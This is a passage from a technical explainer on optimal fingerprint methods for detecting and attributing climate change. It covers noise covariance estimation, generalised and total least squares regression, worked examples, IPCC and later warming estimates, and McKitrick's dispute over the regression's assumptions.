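The difference also affects what a detection establishes. In the 1979 paper, Hasselmann held that the test had examined the signal only in the direction of the filter, so the data gave no support for parts of the predicted pattern that the filter had suppressed. In 1993 he preferred to treat the predicted pattern as a single hypothesis, any part of which could provide evidence for the whole. Both readings give the same statistical significance, and he thought either was defensible. The earlier reading seems safer for anyone interested in a particular region. If a filter gives the Arctic almost no weight, a detection provides very little evidence about whether the model got the Arctic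 right.

### Why a short control run is not enough

The formula needs the inverse of C, which researchers have to estimate from limited data. In Hegerl and North's example, a 1,000-year control run supplied fewer than 33 independent 30-year trends. For a map with 1,000 grid boxes, C contains 1,000 variances and 499,500 separate covariances. Thirty-three sample maps can vary in at most 33 independent patterns, which leaves at least 967 in which they show no variation. Inverting the estimated matrix would mean dividing by those zero variances, so the inverse doesn't exist.

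Patterns with small but non-zero variances also cause problems, because the optimal filter weights each pattern by the amount of signal in it divided by its noise variance. These patterns, called the empirical orthogonal functions of the noise, describe the noise by pattern instead of by place. Statisticians can always find a set of them whose strengths are uncorrelated.

Suppose the noise in each of two regions has a variance of 1, the correlation between them is 0.8, and the model predicts warming of 2 in one region and 1 in the other. The noise consists of two patterns, one in which the regions warm together and one in which they change in opposite directions.

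| | Regions warm together | Regions change in opposite directions |
|---|---|---|
| Signal in this pattern | 2.12 | 0.71 |
| Noise variance | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Optimal weight | 1.18 | 3.54 |

The optimal filter gives the contrast between the regions three times as much weight as their shared warming, although the shared warming contains most of the signal. The filter's signal-to-noise ratio is 2.24, compared with 1.75 for plain projection.

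Now suppose a short control run happens to contain little of the second pattern, and researchers estimate its variance at 0.05 instead of 0.2. They give it a weight of 14.1 and calculate a ratio of 3.54, which looks like a convincing detection. The true ratio with those weights is 1.92. The error has made the filter less sensitive and the result look almost twice as strong as it is. This mistake is more likely with longer lists of patterns, because estimates from small samples tend to understate the variances of the least variable patterns, and the formula gives those patterns more weight.

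The usual remedy is to rank the patterns by their variance and keep only the first few. If eₖ is the kth pattern, g′ₖ the amount of signal in it and σₖ² its noise variance, the filter becomes

f = (g′₁/σ₁²)e₁ + (g′₂/σ₂²)e₂ + … + (g′ₖ/σₖ²)eₖ

and stops there. Researchers now divide only by variances that the control run can estimate reasonably well. Climatologists call this truncation. In the example with fewer than 33 independent trends, Hegerl and North report that the researchers kept ten dimensions, as a compromise between leaving the filter some freedom and relying on poorly sampled noise. The statistician Thomas Bell had found a similar number, 11, to be best with 26 independent samples.

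Truncation loses any signal in the discarded patterns. In the two-region example, keeping only the shared warming would reduce the ratio to 1.58, below what plain projection gives. The leading patterns describe the noise but may not describe the predicted change, so Hegerl and North recommend choosing a reduced set that can represent both. Later researchers have developed ways to estimate C that depend less on how many patterns are kept.

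A second safeguard is to use one set of simulated years to design the filter and another to measure how much noise gets through it. In the example, the second set would give a ratio near 1.92, whatever the first set gave. The filter would still be worse than the best one, but nobody would mistake its result for a strong detection. This protects against errors from small samples, but it doesn't help if both sets come from models that leave out the same slow fluctuations.

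### The 1996 search for greenhouse warming

Hegerl, von Storch, Hasselmann, Santer and colleagues (1996), in *Detecting greenhouse-gas-induced climate change with an optimal fingerprint method*, applied the method to observed temperatures near the surface. They calculated the trend at each point on a global grid over periods of 15 to 30 years, the latest ending in 1994. Their predicted pattern came from a simulation of rising greenhouse gases in a general circulation model that included the ocean.

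They estimated the noise from long control runs of several models, and from the observations after subtracting an estimate of the greenhouse warming. What remained in the observations included the effects of volcanoes, changes in the sun and any human influence they had failed to remove, so it could overstate internal variability. But if the subtraction had also removed some slow natural warming, the estimate would be too low.

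Hegerl and colleagues began by assuming that internal variability had caused the latest 20-year and 30-year trends. They rejected that assumption with a risk of error of less than 2.5% to 5%, depending on the noise estimate. The 5% figure came from one control run in which a single extreme event that they considered questionable dominated the variability.

They also mistakenly described the result as "the probability that the warming is due to our estimated natural variability". The test gives only the probability that internal variability would produce a trend at least this large. If internal variability and greenhouse warming are equally likely at the start, and such a trend has a probability of 0.05 under internal variability and 0.5 under greenhouse warming, Bayes' theorem gives a probability of about 9%, not 5%, that internal variability caused the trend.

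Optimisation raised the signal-to-noise ratio by about 10 to 30% in most cases. That gain is useful for a signal near the threshold of detection, but it is much smaller than some of Hasselmann's idealised examples had suggested. In one, with noise that faded slowly, the optimal filter nearly doubled the ratio. The real filter could not be turned as far away from the noise because it was restricted to a truncated space. In a similar analysis using a combined greenhouse and aerosol pattern, Hegerl and North report gains of 4 to 30%, but with some noise estimates the ratio fell. They also note that the noise estimates for winter and spring differed so much in the structure of variability that optimisation was not really feasible.

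Most of the predicted signal was a rise in the global average. When Hegerl and colleagues removed that average, the remaining pattern matched the observations only modestly. Their method detected significant warming, but the finer geographical pattern contributed little to that result.

They were cautious, claiming to have observed a statistically significant warming with an external cause but stressing that their estimate of internal variability was still uncertain. By 2001 this uncertainty was less worrying, because the IPCC reported that internal variability could not account for the recent changes even if the real fluctuations were at least twice as large as the simulated ones. The technique did not detect every change researchers looked for. *Optimal Fingerprint Methods*, a section of the same IPCC assessment, describes a 2001 study by Reiner Schnur that detected changes in annual temperature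 and its seasonal cycle, but found only small, insignificant changes in precipitation.

### What "optimal" promises

The filter is the best linear weighting if g and C are correct. Bell derived the same formula by looking for the best weighted average of the data, and Gerald North and his colleagues derived it by looking for the most accurate unbiased estimate of the signal's strength. Hegerl and North showed that these approaches and Hasselmann's are essentially the same mathematically. Engineers had long used similar filters to find radio and radar signals.

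An error in g makes a real change harder to find. If the model in the first two-place example wrongly predicts warming only at the noisy place, the filter gives the other place no weight, and the ratio drops from 1.12 to 0.5. But a poor prediction doesn't create false detections, because the test compares the detector with noise that passes through the same filter. As in the satellite study, an error only in the predicted size of the change doesn't matter.

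Errors in C are more serious because C also determines how surprising the result looks. If researchers underestimate all the noise by half, they double the apparent ratio, with or without an optimal filter. An optimal filter may also give too much weight to the patterns whose noise they have underestimated most.

Even if g and C are both correct, this is only a detection test, and a filter designed to find greenhouse warming will also respond to other causes of warming. In the two-place example, greenhouse warming of (1, 1) gives a detector value of 1.25. If a brighter sun warmed the same places by (1.2, 0.9), the value would be 1.20, which is nearly the same. Since most of the signal in the 1996 study was a rise in the global average, almost any external cause that warmed the whole planet would have passed the test.

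Hegerl and colleagues recognised this and said that attributing the warming to greenhouse gases would require more information about how the climate responds to the sun, volcanoes and sulphate aerosols. Hasselmann (1996), in *Multi-pattern fingerprint method for detection and attribution of climate change*, proposed attributing a detected change to one candidate cause only if the data reject all the others. This rule requires a separate pattern for every candidate. Most later studies have fitted several patterns at once by regression.

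## Dividing the change among several causes

Hasselmann's multi-pattern method rejects a candidate cause unless noise could explain the difference between the change expected from that cause and the change that occurred. Ideally the test also allows for errors in the predicted patterns, though these errors are much harder to estimate than the noise.

In *Multi-fingerprint detection and attribution analysis* (1997), Hegerl, Hasselmann and colleagues tried this on surface temperatures with five runs of one climate model. One run included rising greenhouse gases, two included greenhouse gases and sulphate aerosols, and two included reconstructed past changes in the sun. The pattern from the solar runs was too noisy to use and looked much like the greenhouse pattern. They therefore used two patterns, greenhouse gases alone and greenhouse gases with aerosols, and described the solar runs as mixtures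 of those two.

Even these two patterns had a correlation of 0.93, because both mostly show warming nearly everywhere. With the global average removed, the correlation fell to 0.32. Hegerl and colleagues kept the greenhouse pattern whole and added only the part of the second pattern that was statistically independent of it. This part was mainly a relative cooling of the northern mid-latitudes, where most of the sulphate came from.

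They couldn't convincingly distinguish this aerosol component from noise in 30-year trends of annual temperature. They had more success with 50-year trends in northern summer temperature, because sulphates reflect the most sunlight in summer and the amount in the air had grown steadily for 40 to 50 years. The trends for 1946–1995 were inconsistent with greenhouse gases alone at the 95% confidence level, but consistent with greenhouse gases and aerosols together. The trends for 1943–1992, the last 50 years that the solar runs covered, were inconsistent with the sun alone at the 90% level.

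Testing a second season and period after the first gave no clear answer makes a lucky result more likely, though earlier work had suggested that long summer trends were a good place to detect the effect of aerosols. The result for the sun is the weaker of the two because the history of the sun's output was very uncertain. The model also left out the effect of aerosols on clouds, and the test did not allow for model errors.

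### The regression

Later researchers mostly estimate how much of each pattern the observations contain. They write the observations as a sum:

y = Xβ + u

- y is the list of observations, such as temperature changes at many places, heights or times.
- X is a table with one column for each cause. A column lists the changes that a model predicts from that cause alone.
- β is the list of scaling factors, one for each cause.
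- u is internal variability, the noise. Its covariance matrix, C, usually comes from control runs.

With two causes, each observation is β₁ times the first predicted change, plus β₂ times the second, plus noise. A scaling factor (β) of 1 means the model predicted the right size of change. A factor of 0.5 means the real change was half as large as predicted, and a factor of 0 means the observations contain none of that pattern.

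The IPCC's *Appendix 9.A* (2007) explains that the scaling factors allow for errors in the strength of a forcing and of the model's response to it. They can't correct a pattern with the wrong shape. If the shape is wrong, a low factor may mean only that the calculation was "looking in the wrong direction", as Allen and Stott (2003) put it in *Estimating signal amplitudes in optimal fingerprinting, part I*. The equation also assumes that the effects of different causes add up, which seems to be a fair approximation for greenhouse gases and aerosols.

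The standard estimate of the scaling factors, called generalised least squares, is

β̂ = (XᵀC⁻¹X)⁻¹XᵀC⁻¹y

and its covariance matrix is

Var(β̂) = (XᵀC⁻¹X)⁻¹.

The formula gives the factors that minimize the mismatch between y and Xβ̂, with mismatches weighted more heavily where there is little noise. The standard errors of the factors are the square roots of the diagonal entries of Var(β̂). A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate.

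With only one column, g, the regression reduces to Hasselmann's optimal filter. The scaling factor equals the detector, gᵀC⁻¹y, divided by gᵀC⁻¹g, the value the detector would have if the prediction were exactly right. The scaling factor's standard error is 1/R, where R is the signal-to-noise ratio, so a ratio of 2 gives a standard error of 0.5. Appendix 12.1 of the IPCC's 2001 assessment is titled "Optimal Detection is Regression".

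### Three layers and two causes

The numbers in this example are invented. A model predicts how greenhouse gases and a brighter sun would each change the temperature of three layers, in °C. The noise in each layer is independent of the noise in the others and has a standard deviation of 0.1°C.

| Layer | Greenhouse pattern | Solar pattern | Observed | Best fit | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
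| Surface | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Lower stratosphere | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.6 | −0.50 | −0.10 |
| Upper stratosphere | −2 | 1 | −1.9 | −1.93 | 0.03 |

Because the noise is the same everywhere, C drops out of the estimate, and the formula reduces to two equations:

5.25β₁ − 1.25β₂ = 5.0

−1.25β₁ + 2.25β₂ = −1.3

The 5.25 is the sum of the squared entries in the greenhouse pattern, and the 2.25 is the same sum for the solar pattern. The −1.25 comes from multiplying the matching entries of the two patterns and adding the results. The numbers on the right come from doing the same with each pattern and the observations. The solution is β₁ = 0.94 for greenhouse gases and β₂ = −0.06 for the sun.

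The variance formula gives 0.01 × 2.25/10.25 for the greenhouse factor and 0.01 × 5.25/10.25 for the solar factor, where 10.25 is 5.25 × 2.25 − 1.25². The 95% intervals are therefore 0.94 ± 0.09 and −0.06 ± 0.14. Multiplying each factor by the predicted surface change converts it to degrees. Greenhouse gases account for 0.94°C of surface warming. The sun accounts for −0.06 ± 0.14°C, so its effect is not detectable.

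If only the surface measurement existed, there would be a single equation:

β₁ + β₂ = 0.9

Greenhouse gases could have caused all of the warming, or the sun could have, or each could have caused half. A greenhouse factor of 5 and a solar factor of −4.1 would fit just as well. A better thermometer wouldn't help distinguish the causes, because the predicted warming is the same for both. Real surface data are a little less ambiguous, since the two causes produce somewhat different geographic patterns of warming and grew at different times.

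### Zero, one and what lies between

Researchers usually consider a cause detected if the interval for its scaling factor lies entirely above 0. If the interval also includes 1, they consider the observations consistent with the predicted size of the effect, which supports attribution.

In the three-layer example, the greenhouse interval runs from 0.85 to 1.03 and satisfies both rules. The solar interval runs from −0.20 to 0.08. It includes zero, so no solar effect is detected, and it excludes one, so the data are also inconsistent with a solar effect of the predicted size.

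Under the second rule, an interval of 0.2 to 3 passes even though the model could be exaggerating the effect fivefold or understating it threefold, while a much more precise interval of 0.7 to 0.9 fails. Jones, Stott and Mitchell (2016), in *Uncertainties in the attribution of greenhouse gas warming*, note that by 2013 the IPCC no longer required the interval to include 1, provided that experts could explain the discrepancy. Dropping the requirement is reasonable if the aim is to measure an effect, but it leaves more to judgement.

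The IPCC warned in 2001 that two causes may each pass the detection test separately but fail it jointly at the same significance level. A joint test uses a region of possible pairs of scaling factors instead of two separate intervals.

The result also depends on which causes are in X. When Jones and colleagues fitted the greenhouse pattern by itself, they detected it with all 15 of their climate models, but the scaling factor was almost always below 1. With no aerosol pattern to cancel part of the warming, the regression had to shrink the greenhouse pattern to match the smaller net change, so the low factors didn't necessarily mean that the models exaggerated the greenhouse effect. The IPCC therefore advised in 2007 that X should contain at least separate human and natural patterns.

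### Checking what the fit leaves over

Every interval depends on C, and climate models tend to simulate too little variability at small scales, so optimisation can give those scales too much weight. Allen and Tett (1999), in *Checking for model consistency in optimal fingerprinting*, warned that this could cause a false detection. They proposed checking whether the part of the data that the regression leaves unexplained looks like the model's internal variability, a check now called the residual consistency test.

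The test adds up the squared leftovers, each measured against the noise expected there:

r² = (y − Xβ̂)ᵀC⁻¹(y − Xβ̂)

If the patterns and the noise estimate are right, r² should be close to the number of noise patterns kept in the analysis minus the number of scaling factors fitted. It varies around that value by chance, following a chi-squared distribution. Because researchers estimate C from a limited control run, they use the related F distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in that estimate.

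In the three-layer example, the expected value of r² is 3 − 2 = 1. The actual value is 1.2, well below the 95% limit of 3.8, so the fit passes. If the assumed noise were 0.05 instead of 0.1, r² would be 4.8 and the fit would fail. Fitting the sun alone gives an r² of about 400 against a limit of 6, because no rescaling of the sun's pattern can produce a cooler upper stratosphere and a warmer surface together.

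A high value means that something is wrong, but several faults can produce it. The model may have too little noise, a predicted pattern may have the wrong shape, or X may leave out a cause. A very low value can mean that the model has too much noise, or that the regression has enough patterns to fit the noise as well as the signal.

Passing the test does not show that the model's variability is adequate. Allen and Tett proposed restricting the analysis to those features of the climate in which that variability "cannot be shown to be deficient", which is a weaker standard. If the real noise were twice the assumed noise in the three-layer example, the test would miss the error about two times in three. With 30 leftover numbers instead of one, it would almost always catch an error of that kind, but it could still miss one confined to a few slow fluctuations. Allen and Stott later acknowledged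 that the original formula was approximate and made the test somewhat too easy to pass, so they advised caution about results that barely pass.

Allen and Tett applied the test to weather balloon records of how temperature trends vary with height. They detected the effect of greenhouse gases with high confidence, but the combined effect of sulphates and ozone loss was less clear. They used the size of the greenhouse gas signal to estimate climate sensitivity, the eventual surface warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, at 1.2 to 3.4°C. They cautioned that noise in the predicted patterns could make the upper end as much as 25% too low.

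### Noise in the predictions

Each column of X is a pattern averaged from a few model runs, so it still contains some of the model's internal variability. Ordinary regression treats the columns as exact, so this noise biases the scaling factors towards zero.

For example, suppose that the squares of the true predicted changes add up to 4 and that the noise in a single run adds 1. The formula divides by the total, 5, when it should divide by 4. Even if the model is perfect, the scaling factor will be about 0.8, so the model will wrongly appear to overestimate the warming. Averaging four runs cuts the added noise to 0.25 and raises the factor to about 0.94.

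Some early studies avoided the problem by taking the pattern from simulations of the mid-21st century, when the predicted warming is so large that noise hardly matters. But a future pattern can't show how each cause's effect developed over the 20th century, and it is no use for past changes in the sun or volcanoes.

Allen and Stott used a different regression method, total least squares. On a graph with predicted changes on the horizontal axis and observed changes on the vertical axis, the scaling factor is the slope of the best-fitting line. Ordinary least squares measures only the vertical distance from each point to the line, which treats all the noise as if it were in the observations. Total least squares rescales the data so that both axes have equal noise, then measures the shortest distance from each point to the line. This accounts for noise in the predictions as well and removes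 the bias.

Accounting for noise in the model's trend also changes the upper limits on the scaling factor, sometimes drastically. Allen and Stott give an example with an observed trend of 2 units and an average trend of 1 unit from four model runs. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 in the observations and 0.5 in the model average. Both approaches give a best estimate of 2 for the scaling factor. Under ordinary regression, the chance that the real response is more than 4.5 times the model's true response is about 0.6%. Including the noise in the model's trend raises that chance to about 13%, because the model's true trend may well be smaller than 1, which would make the scaling factor larger.

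If the predicted pattern is weak enough, the interval for the scaling factor may have no upper limit. Allen and Stott describe a line whose angle could be anywhere from 40° to 95°. The slope is about 0.84 at 40° and infinite at 90°, so the data give only a lower limit. The model's true response could be zero, and no multiple of zero would match the observations.

Running the model more times is a better solution where computing power permits, as Allen and Stott themselves stress. They suggest that three or four runs may be enough for recent greenhouse warming, but the weaker solar signal needs more. Total least squares in this form also assumes that internal variability is the only error in the predicted patterns, so it doesn't allow for another model predicting a different shape. McKitrick has since disputed whether total least squares is reliable for detection at all.

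### Why greenhouse gases and aerosols are hard to separate

When two patterns resemble each other, the uncertainty of each scaling factor grows. If r is the correlation between the patterns, including their averages and weighted by the noise, each standard error is larger than it would be for unrelated patterns by a factor of

1 ÷ √(1 − r²).

A correlation of 0.8 multiplies the standard errors by 1.7, and a correlation of 0.97 by about 4. The sign of the correlation makes no difference, so aerosol cooling with nearly the reverse pattern of greenhouse warming increases the errors as much as a second source of warming with nearly the same pattern would.

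Another invented example has two regions, again with independent noise of 0.1°C in each:

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gases | +1.6°C | +1.4°C |
| Aerosols | −0.6°C | −0.3°C |
| Observed | +1.0°C | +1.1°C |

Both scaling factors are exactly 1. Averaged over the two regions, the regression attributes 1.5 ± 0.55°C of warming to greenhouse gases and −0.45 ± 0.52°C to aerosols. The aerosol range includes zero, so the regression does not detect an aerosol effect. The total human contribution, 1.05 ± 0.14°C, is less uncertain because the errors in the two estimates mostly cancel when added. If chance had made the north 0.1°C cooler, the estimates would change to 1.63°C of greenhouse warming and 0.63°C of aerosol cooling, but the total would fall only to 1.00°C.

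Jones and colleagues found the same thing in real data. They used the 15 models to explain surface temperatures from 1906 to 2005, when the world warmed at 0.65°C per century. The models' patterns for greenhouse gases alone and for all forcings together typically had a correlation of about 0.8. When Jones and colleagues fitted separate patterns for greenhouse gases, other human influences and natural forcings, they detected the influence of greenhouse gases with only 8 of the 15 models. Among those 8, the estimated greenhouse warming ranged from 0.36–0.82°C per century with one model to 1.32–4.22°C with another. Rescaling the models in the regression is supposed to bring their results closer together, but it moved them further apart.

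Combining all human influences into one pattern made their effect detectable with every model. The estimates then covered a narrower range, from 0.40–0.59 to 0.64–0.77°C per century, close to the observed rate. Natural forcings alone could not explain the change with any model, because either their scaling factor was indistinguishable from 0 or the leftover variation failed the consistency test.

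Estimates based on different models agree on the human total but differ widely on its parts. Jones and colleagues estimated how much greenhouse warming each model's total implied, and the results ranged from about 0.6–0.8°C per century for one model to 1.8–3.0°C for another. This is partly because the models agree fairly well about the greenhouse pattern but not about the pattern for aerosols and other human influences. Correlations between models ranged from 0.68 to 0.97 for greenhouse gases and from −0.35 to 0.87 for the other human influences.

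Jones and colleagues obtained steadier results by fitting greenhouse gases as one pattern and everything else as another. They then detected the influence of greenhouse gases with all 15 models, and the average of the models gave greenhouse warming of 0.87 to 1.22°C per century, partly offset by 0.22 to 0.54°C of cooling. But this method gives aerosols, volcanoes and the sun the same scaling factor. If a model exaggerates aerosol cooling but gets volcanoes right, the regression can't reduce the aerosol cooling without making the volcanic effect too small.

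### How much warming each cause produced

The IPCC's 2021 estimates of human-caused warming relied partly on a regression in *Constraining human contributions to observed warming since the pre-industrial period* (Gillett, Kirchmeier-Young and colleagues, 2021). The study used 13 CMIP6 models that had simulated the period with all forcings, with aerosols alone and with natural forcings alone. Subtracting the aerosol and natural runs from the all-forcings runs gave the greenhouse pattern, which therefore also includes the effects of ozone and land-use changes.

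Gillett and colleagues reduced the observations from 1850 to 2019 to 34 five-year averages of global temperature. Their analysis uses no information about geography or height, so it distinguishes the causes only by their timing. In the simulations, nearly all the warming from human influences combined occurred from the 1960s onwards, while volcanic eruptions caused short dips. They used global averages because models disagree about regional patterns, so adding regional detail may not make the result more reliable. Using separate averages for the two hemispheres changed the limits for human-caused warming by at most 0.12°C.

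An analysis using two patterns, one for human and one for natural influences, detected human influence with 12 of 13 climate models. The exception simulated almost no warming before 1980. With three patterns, the analysis detected the influence of greenhouse gases with 11 models but that of aerosols with only 6. Six of the 13 models failed the residual consistency test, and most of those seemed too cool in the middle of the 20th century.

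The main results come from the average of all 13 models, which passed the test. Human influence warmed the world by 0.9 to 1.3°C between 1850–1900 and 2010–2019. Greenhouse gases warmed it by 1.2 to 1.9°C, aerosols cooled it by 0.1 to 0.7°C, and natural forcings had almost no effect. The best scaling factor was close to 1 for greenhouse gases and 0.76 for aerosols, which suggests that the models simulate about 30% too much aerosol cooling.

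Averaging models can make the intervals too narrow, because the regression ignores the differences between the models. Gillett and colleagues checked for this by leaving out one model at a time, treating its simulations as observations, and estimating each cause's contribution from the other 12 models. Over 105 simulations, the 90% intervals contained the right answer 91% of the time for greenhouse gases, 90% for aerosols and 79% for natural forcings. This is reassuring if the real climate behaves like another model in the collection, but the check can't reveal an error that all the models share.

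The choice of simulations also affects how well the causes can be separated. The Eos article *Framework for fingerprinting human influence on climate* reports that, when Li and colleagues ran tests on simulated data, they isolated greenhouse warming best by using runs with all forcings, aerosols alone and natural forcings alone. Gillett and colleagues had used the same set. Jones and colleagues had greenhouse-only runs instead of aerosol-only runs, so they had to find the weaker aerosol signal by subtraction, which leaves it very noisy.

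Ribes, Qasmi and Gillett (2021) provide further figures. The table compares these estimates with the ranges that the IPCC adopted in 2021, all in °C relative to pre-industrial times.

| Estimate | Period | All human influence | Greenhouse gases | Aerosols or other human influences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gillett and colleagues | 2010–2019 | 0.9 to 1.3 | 1.2 to 1.9 | −0.7 to −0.1 |
| Ribes and colleagues | 2020 | 1.00 to 1.30 | 1.21 to 1.87 | −0.67 to −0.11 |
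| Li and colleagues | Industrial period, 1.5°C of warming | Not given | 1.4 to 2.3 | −1.2 to −0.2 |
| IPCC assessment | 2010–2019 | 0.8 to 1.3 | 1.0 to 2.0 | −0.8 to 0.0 |

The rows aren't fully comparable, because the periods differ, researchers group ozone with different causes, and definitions of global temperature vary. The data set that Gillett and colleagues mainly used shows 0.94°C of warming, but it has gaps and uses water temperatures over the sea. They multiplied that figure by 1.17, a ratio taken from the models, to estimate that the air near the surface had warmed by 1.10°C worldwide.

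*Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster et al., 2026), the latest annual update, puts human-induced warming at 1.37°C in 2025, rising at 0.27°C per decade (range 0.2 to 0.4°C). This is higher than the IPCC's best estimate of 1.07°C mainly because it is for 2025 alone, not the 2010–2019 average. At the current rate, the 10.5 years from the middle of that decade to mid-2025 would add about 0.28°C.

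Forster and colleagues attribute the high rate of warming to record greenhouse gas emissions and weaker aerosol cooling. As the air gets cleaner, greenhouse warming that aerosols had offset emerges. How much more could emerge depends on the size of the aerosol cooling, which the regressions have so far narrowed only to roughly 0.1 to 0.7°C.

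## The dispute over the regression's assumptions

The estimates and intervals from a fingerprint regression depend on assumptions about the noise. Ross McKitrick, the economist who later co-wrote the US Energy Department's report, argues that climatologists misstated those assumptions in 1999 and have not tested them properly since. He published a critique of Allen and Tett's paper in the same journal, Climate Dynamics, in August 2021, a day after the IPCC released its sixth assessment. Two further papers argue that total least squares, the method Allen and Stott introduced in 2003, tends to exaggerate human influence.

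### Two conditions, and what happens when they fail

The Gauss–Markov theorem gives conditions under which least squares is the best linear unbiased estimator. An estimator is unbiased if its estimates would be right on average over many repetitions with fresh noise. The best linear unbiased estimator is the one whose estimates vary least between repetitions.

The first condition is that the noise has the same variance in every observation and is uncorrelated between observations. If the condition fails, the scaling factor is still right on average, but it is less precise than it could be and the usual formula gives the wrong uncertainty. In the earlier two-place example, the predicted change was 1 at both places and the noise variances were 4 and 1. Averaging the two readings gives a scaling factor with a standard error of 1.12, and the optimal weights reduce that to 0.89. A researcher who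 averaged the readings and assumed a variance of 1 at both places would report a standard error of 0.71. Raw climate data never meet this condition, which is why fingerprint studies weight them by the inverse of the covariance matrix.

The second condition, which McKitrick calls conditional independence, is that the errors average zero whatever the predicted patterns look like. It fails when something left out of the regression resembles a pattern that is in it. The scaling factor is then biased, and collecting more data of the same kind doesn't correct this.

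In the three-layer example, the greenhouse pattern was 1°C at the surface, −0.5°C in the lower stratosphere and −2°C in the upper stratosphere. Suppose the true scaling factor is 1, but ozone loss has also cooled the lower stratosphere by 0.3°C and the upper stratosphere by 0.6°C. Without noise, the observations would be 1.0, −0.8 and −2.6°C. Fitting the greenhouse pattern alone gives a scaling factor of 1.26, because much of the ozone cooling looks like greenhouse cooling. Better thermometers would narrow the interval but leave the estimate at 1.26.

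Omitting a cause can also lower the factor. The IPCC reported in 2001 that in Allen and Tett's balloon study, the model's response to greenhouse gases alone appeared unrealistically strong, but its combined response to greenhouse gases, sulphates and ozone loss was about the right size.

### The condition that Allen and Tett left out

Allen and Tett wrote that weighting the data by the simulated noise gives the best linear unbiased estimate by construction. McKitrick, in *The IPCC's attribution methodology is fundamentally flawed*, objects that the weighting addresses only the first condition. Allen and Tett didn't mention the second, and he has found no later fingerprint study that states it or discusses how to test it.

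He is right that the theorem needs both. Recent statistical work also makes weaker claims for the method than the 1999 paper did. *Adaptable Fingerprinting with Nonlinear Shrinkage for Climate Change Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes the estimator as best only under the "idealized assumption" that researchers know the inverse of the covariance matrix exactly, which they never do.

A condition missing from a proof can still hold in the data, but McKitrick says this one routinely fails. His evidence is a 2019 draft in which he ran regressions of Allen and Tett's type with nine climate models. By his account, the regressions failed standard tests of conditional independence, and the greenhouse signal was no longer detectable after he applied the usual remedies. The Journal of Climate rejected the draft after several rounds of review. McKitrick says that Tett and one other reviewer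 supported publication, while another reviewer and the editor disliked the alternative method he proposed. He then published the theoretical part separately as the 2021 critique, which therefore contains no new estimate of greenhouse warming. The regression results, which would do the most damage to past studies, did not pass review.

Climatologists also knew of the underlying problem, though they didn't use McKitrick's name for it. In 2007 the IPCC advised fitting separate patterns for at least human and natural causes. This is a precaution against omitted causes, but it can't cover one that nobody has thought of.

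### Weights that come from a simulation

Three more of McKitrick's objections concern the weights. Control runs contain random variability, so the weights are partly random. Researchers keep only the leading patterns of noise, so the weighted data can't meet the first condition in full. He also argues that nobody can show that the scaling factors are unbiased, because the estimated covariance matrix usually has no inverse.

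The statistician Hanyue Chen and colleagues responded with a review of the method in a 2022 preprint. McKitrick reports in *Climate attribution method overstates “fingerprints” of external forcing* that he refereed their paper for Climate Dynamics, that the journal rejected it, and that he was surprised to find it published there later. He calls the paper a partial response to his critique.

Chen and colleagues find that the method withstands much of the criticism if the control runs are independent of the observations and give a consistent estimate of the noise covariance, meaning one that converges on the true covariance as the amount of simulated data grows. If the runs are independent but the covariance estimate is not consistent, the regression estimator remains unbiased under routine conditions but is no longer optimal.

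A line of algebra shows why independence does so much of the work. If W is the table of weights, the estimated scaling factors are

β̂ = β + (XᵀWX)⁻¹XᵀWu.

The last term is the error. If the noise u averages zero whatever X and W are, so does the error, and β̂ is right on average. For this to hold, W doesn't have to be the true inverse of the covariance matrix or keep every noise pattern. In the two-place example, the weights 3 and 1 wrongly favour the noisier place but still give the right scaling factor on average, though with a standard error of 1.52 instead of 0.89. McKitrick's claim that truncation makes it impossible to show unbiasedness is therefore too strong. One textbook proof uses an invertible matrix, but other proofs don't need it.

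Independence is also fairly easy to defend, since the random weather in a control run has no connection with the real weather. A noise estimate taken partly from the observations, like one of those in the 1996 study, would not be independent. But the "routine conditions" must include the one McKitrick says nobody tests, that u averages zero given the patterns in X. Chen and colleagues' argument answers the three objections about the weights but does not show that the list of causes is complete.

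Their second condition depends on the quality of the climate models. If it fails, the estimate is less efficient and its reported standard error can also be wrong. For example, someone who relied on a model that gave noise variances of one-third and 1 would choose the weights 3 and 1 and report a standard error of 0.5, when the true figure is 1.52.

McKitrick suggests avoiding simulated weights by using ordinary least squares with a correction that the econometrician Halbert White published in 1980. White's correction gives valid standard errors when the noise variance differs between observations. But in its usual form it assumes that the errors are uncorrelated with one another, which is false for a temperature map because El Niño alone affects many places at once. Climatologists have instead tried to improve the covariance estimate by "regularising" it, which means blending it with a simpler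 matrix so that no variance comes out close to zero. In simulations, *Application of regularised optimal fingerprinting to attribution. Part I* found this more accurate on average than keeping any fixed number of noise patterns. McKitrick replies that regularising solves the problem of the missing inverse but not the theoretical one, which is a fair objection as far as conditional independence is concerned.

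### Does the test assume its conclusion?

McKitrick also argues that the method is circular. To test the hypothesis that greenhouse gases have no effect, researchers need to know how much the climate would vary if it were true. They estimate this from models in which greenhouse gases have a large effect, so in his view they assume the hypothesis is false in order to test it.

This seems to me the weakest of his premises if taken literally.

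Greenhouse gas concentrations never change in a control run, so the model's response to added gas doesn't enter the noise estimate. The predicted greenhouse pattern comes from the model, but its scaling factor would still be near 0 if the observations contained nothing like it.

A milder version of the charge is more plausible. Some of the processes that amplify greenhouse warming in a model, such as changes in clouds and sea ice, also amplify its natural swings, so a model that is wrong about one may be wrong about the other. But a model with exaggerated feedbacks would probably vary too much, which would make detection harder. The charge then depends on whether models simulate internal variability well, which is Chen and colleagues' second condition.

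Myles Allen said in a short email reply to the newspaper The Epoch Times that standard models may overstate the noise, so the 1999 method could be "overly conservative" (*Statistical Method Used to Link Climate Change to Greenhouse Gases Challenged*, 2021). In 1999, Allen and Tett had worried about the opposite error, too little simulated variability at small scales. The two statements are compatible because a model can overstate variability at some scales and understate it at others, but the reply doesn't establish which error matters more in a given study.

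### What the residual test can catch

Allen and Tett's safeguard was the residual consistency test. McKitrick objects that they never stated its null hypothesis mathematically, proved how the test statistic is distributed, or worked out how often the test would detect a given fault. The test can't identify which Gauss–Markov condition a regression violates or confirm that either one holds.

He gives an example in which the test always passes. If the noise variances used in the test are slightly larger than the squared leftovers at every point, each leftover contributes less than 1 to the total, which then stays below the limit even if an omitted cause has biased the scaling factors. The example proves that passing the test doesn't guarantee unbiased scaling factors. It shows little about how often the problem arises, because a control run made without reference to the leftovers would match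 them this closely only by luck.

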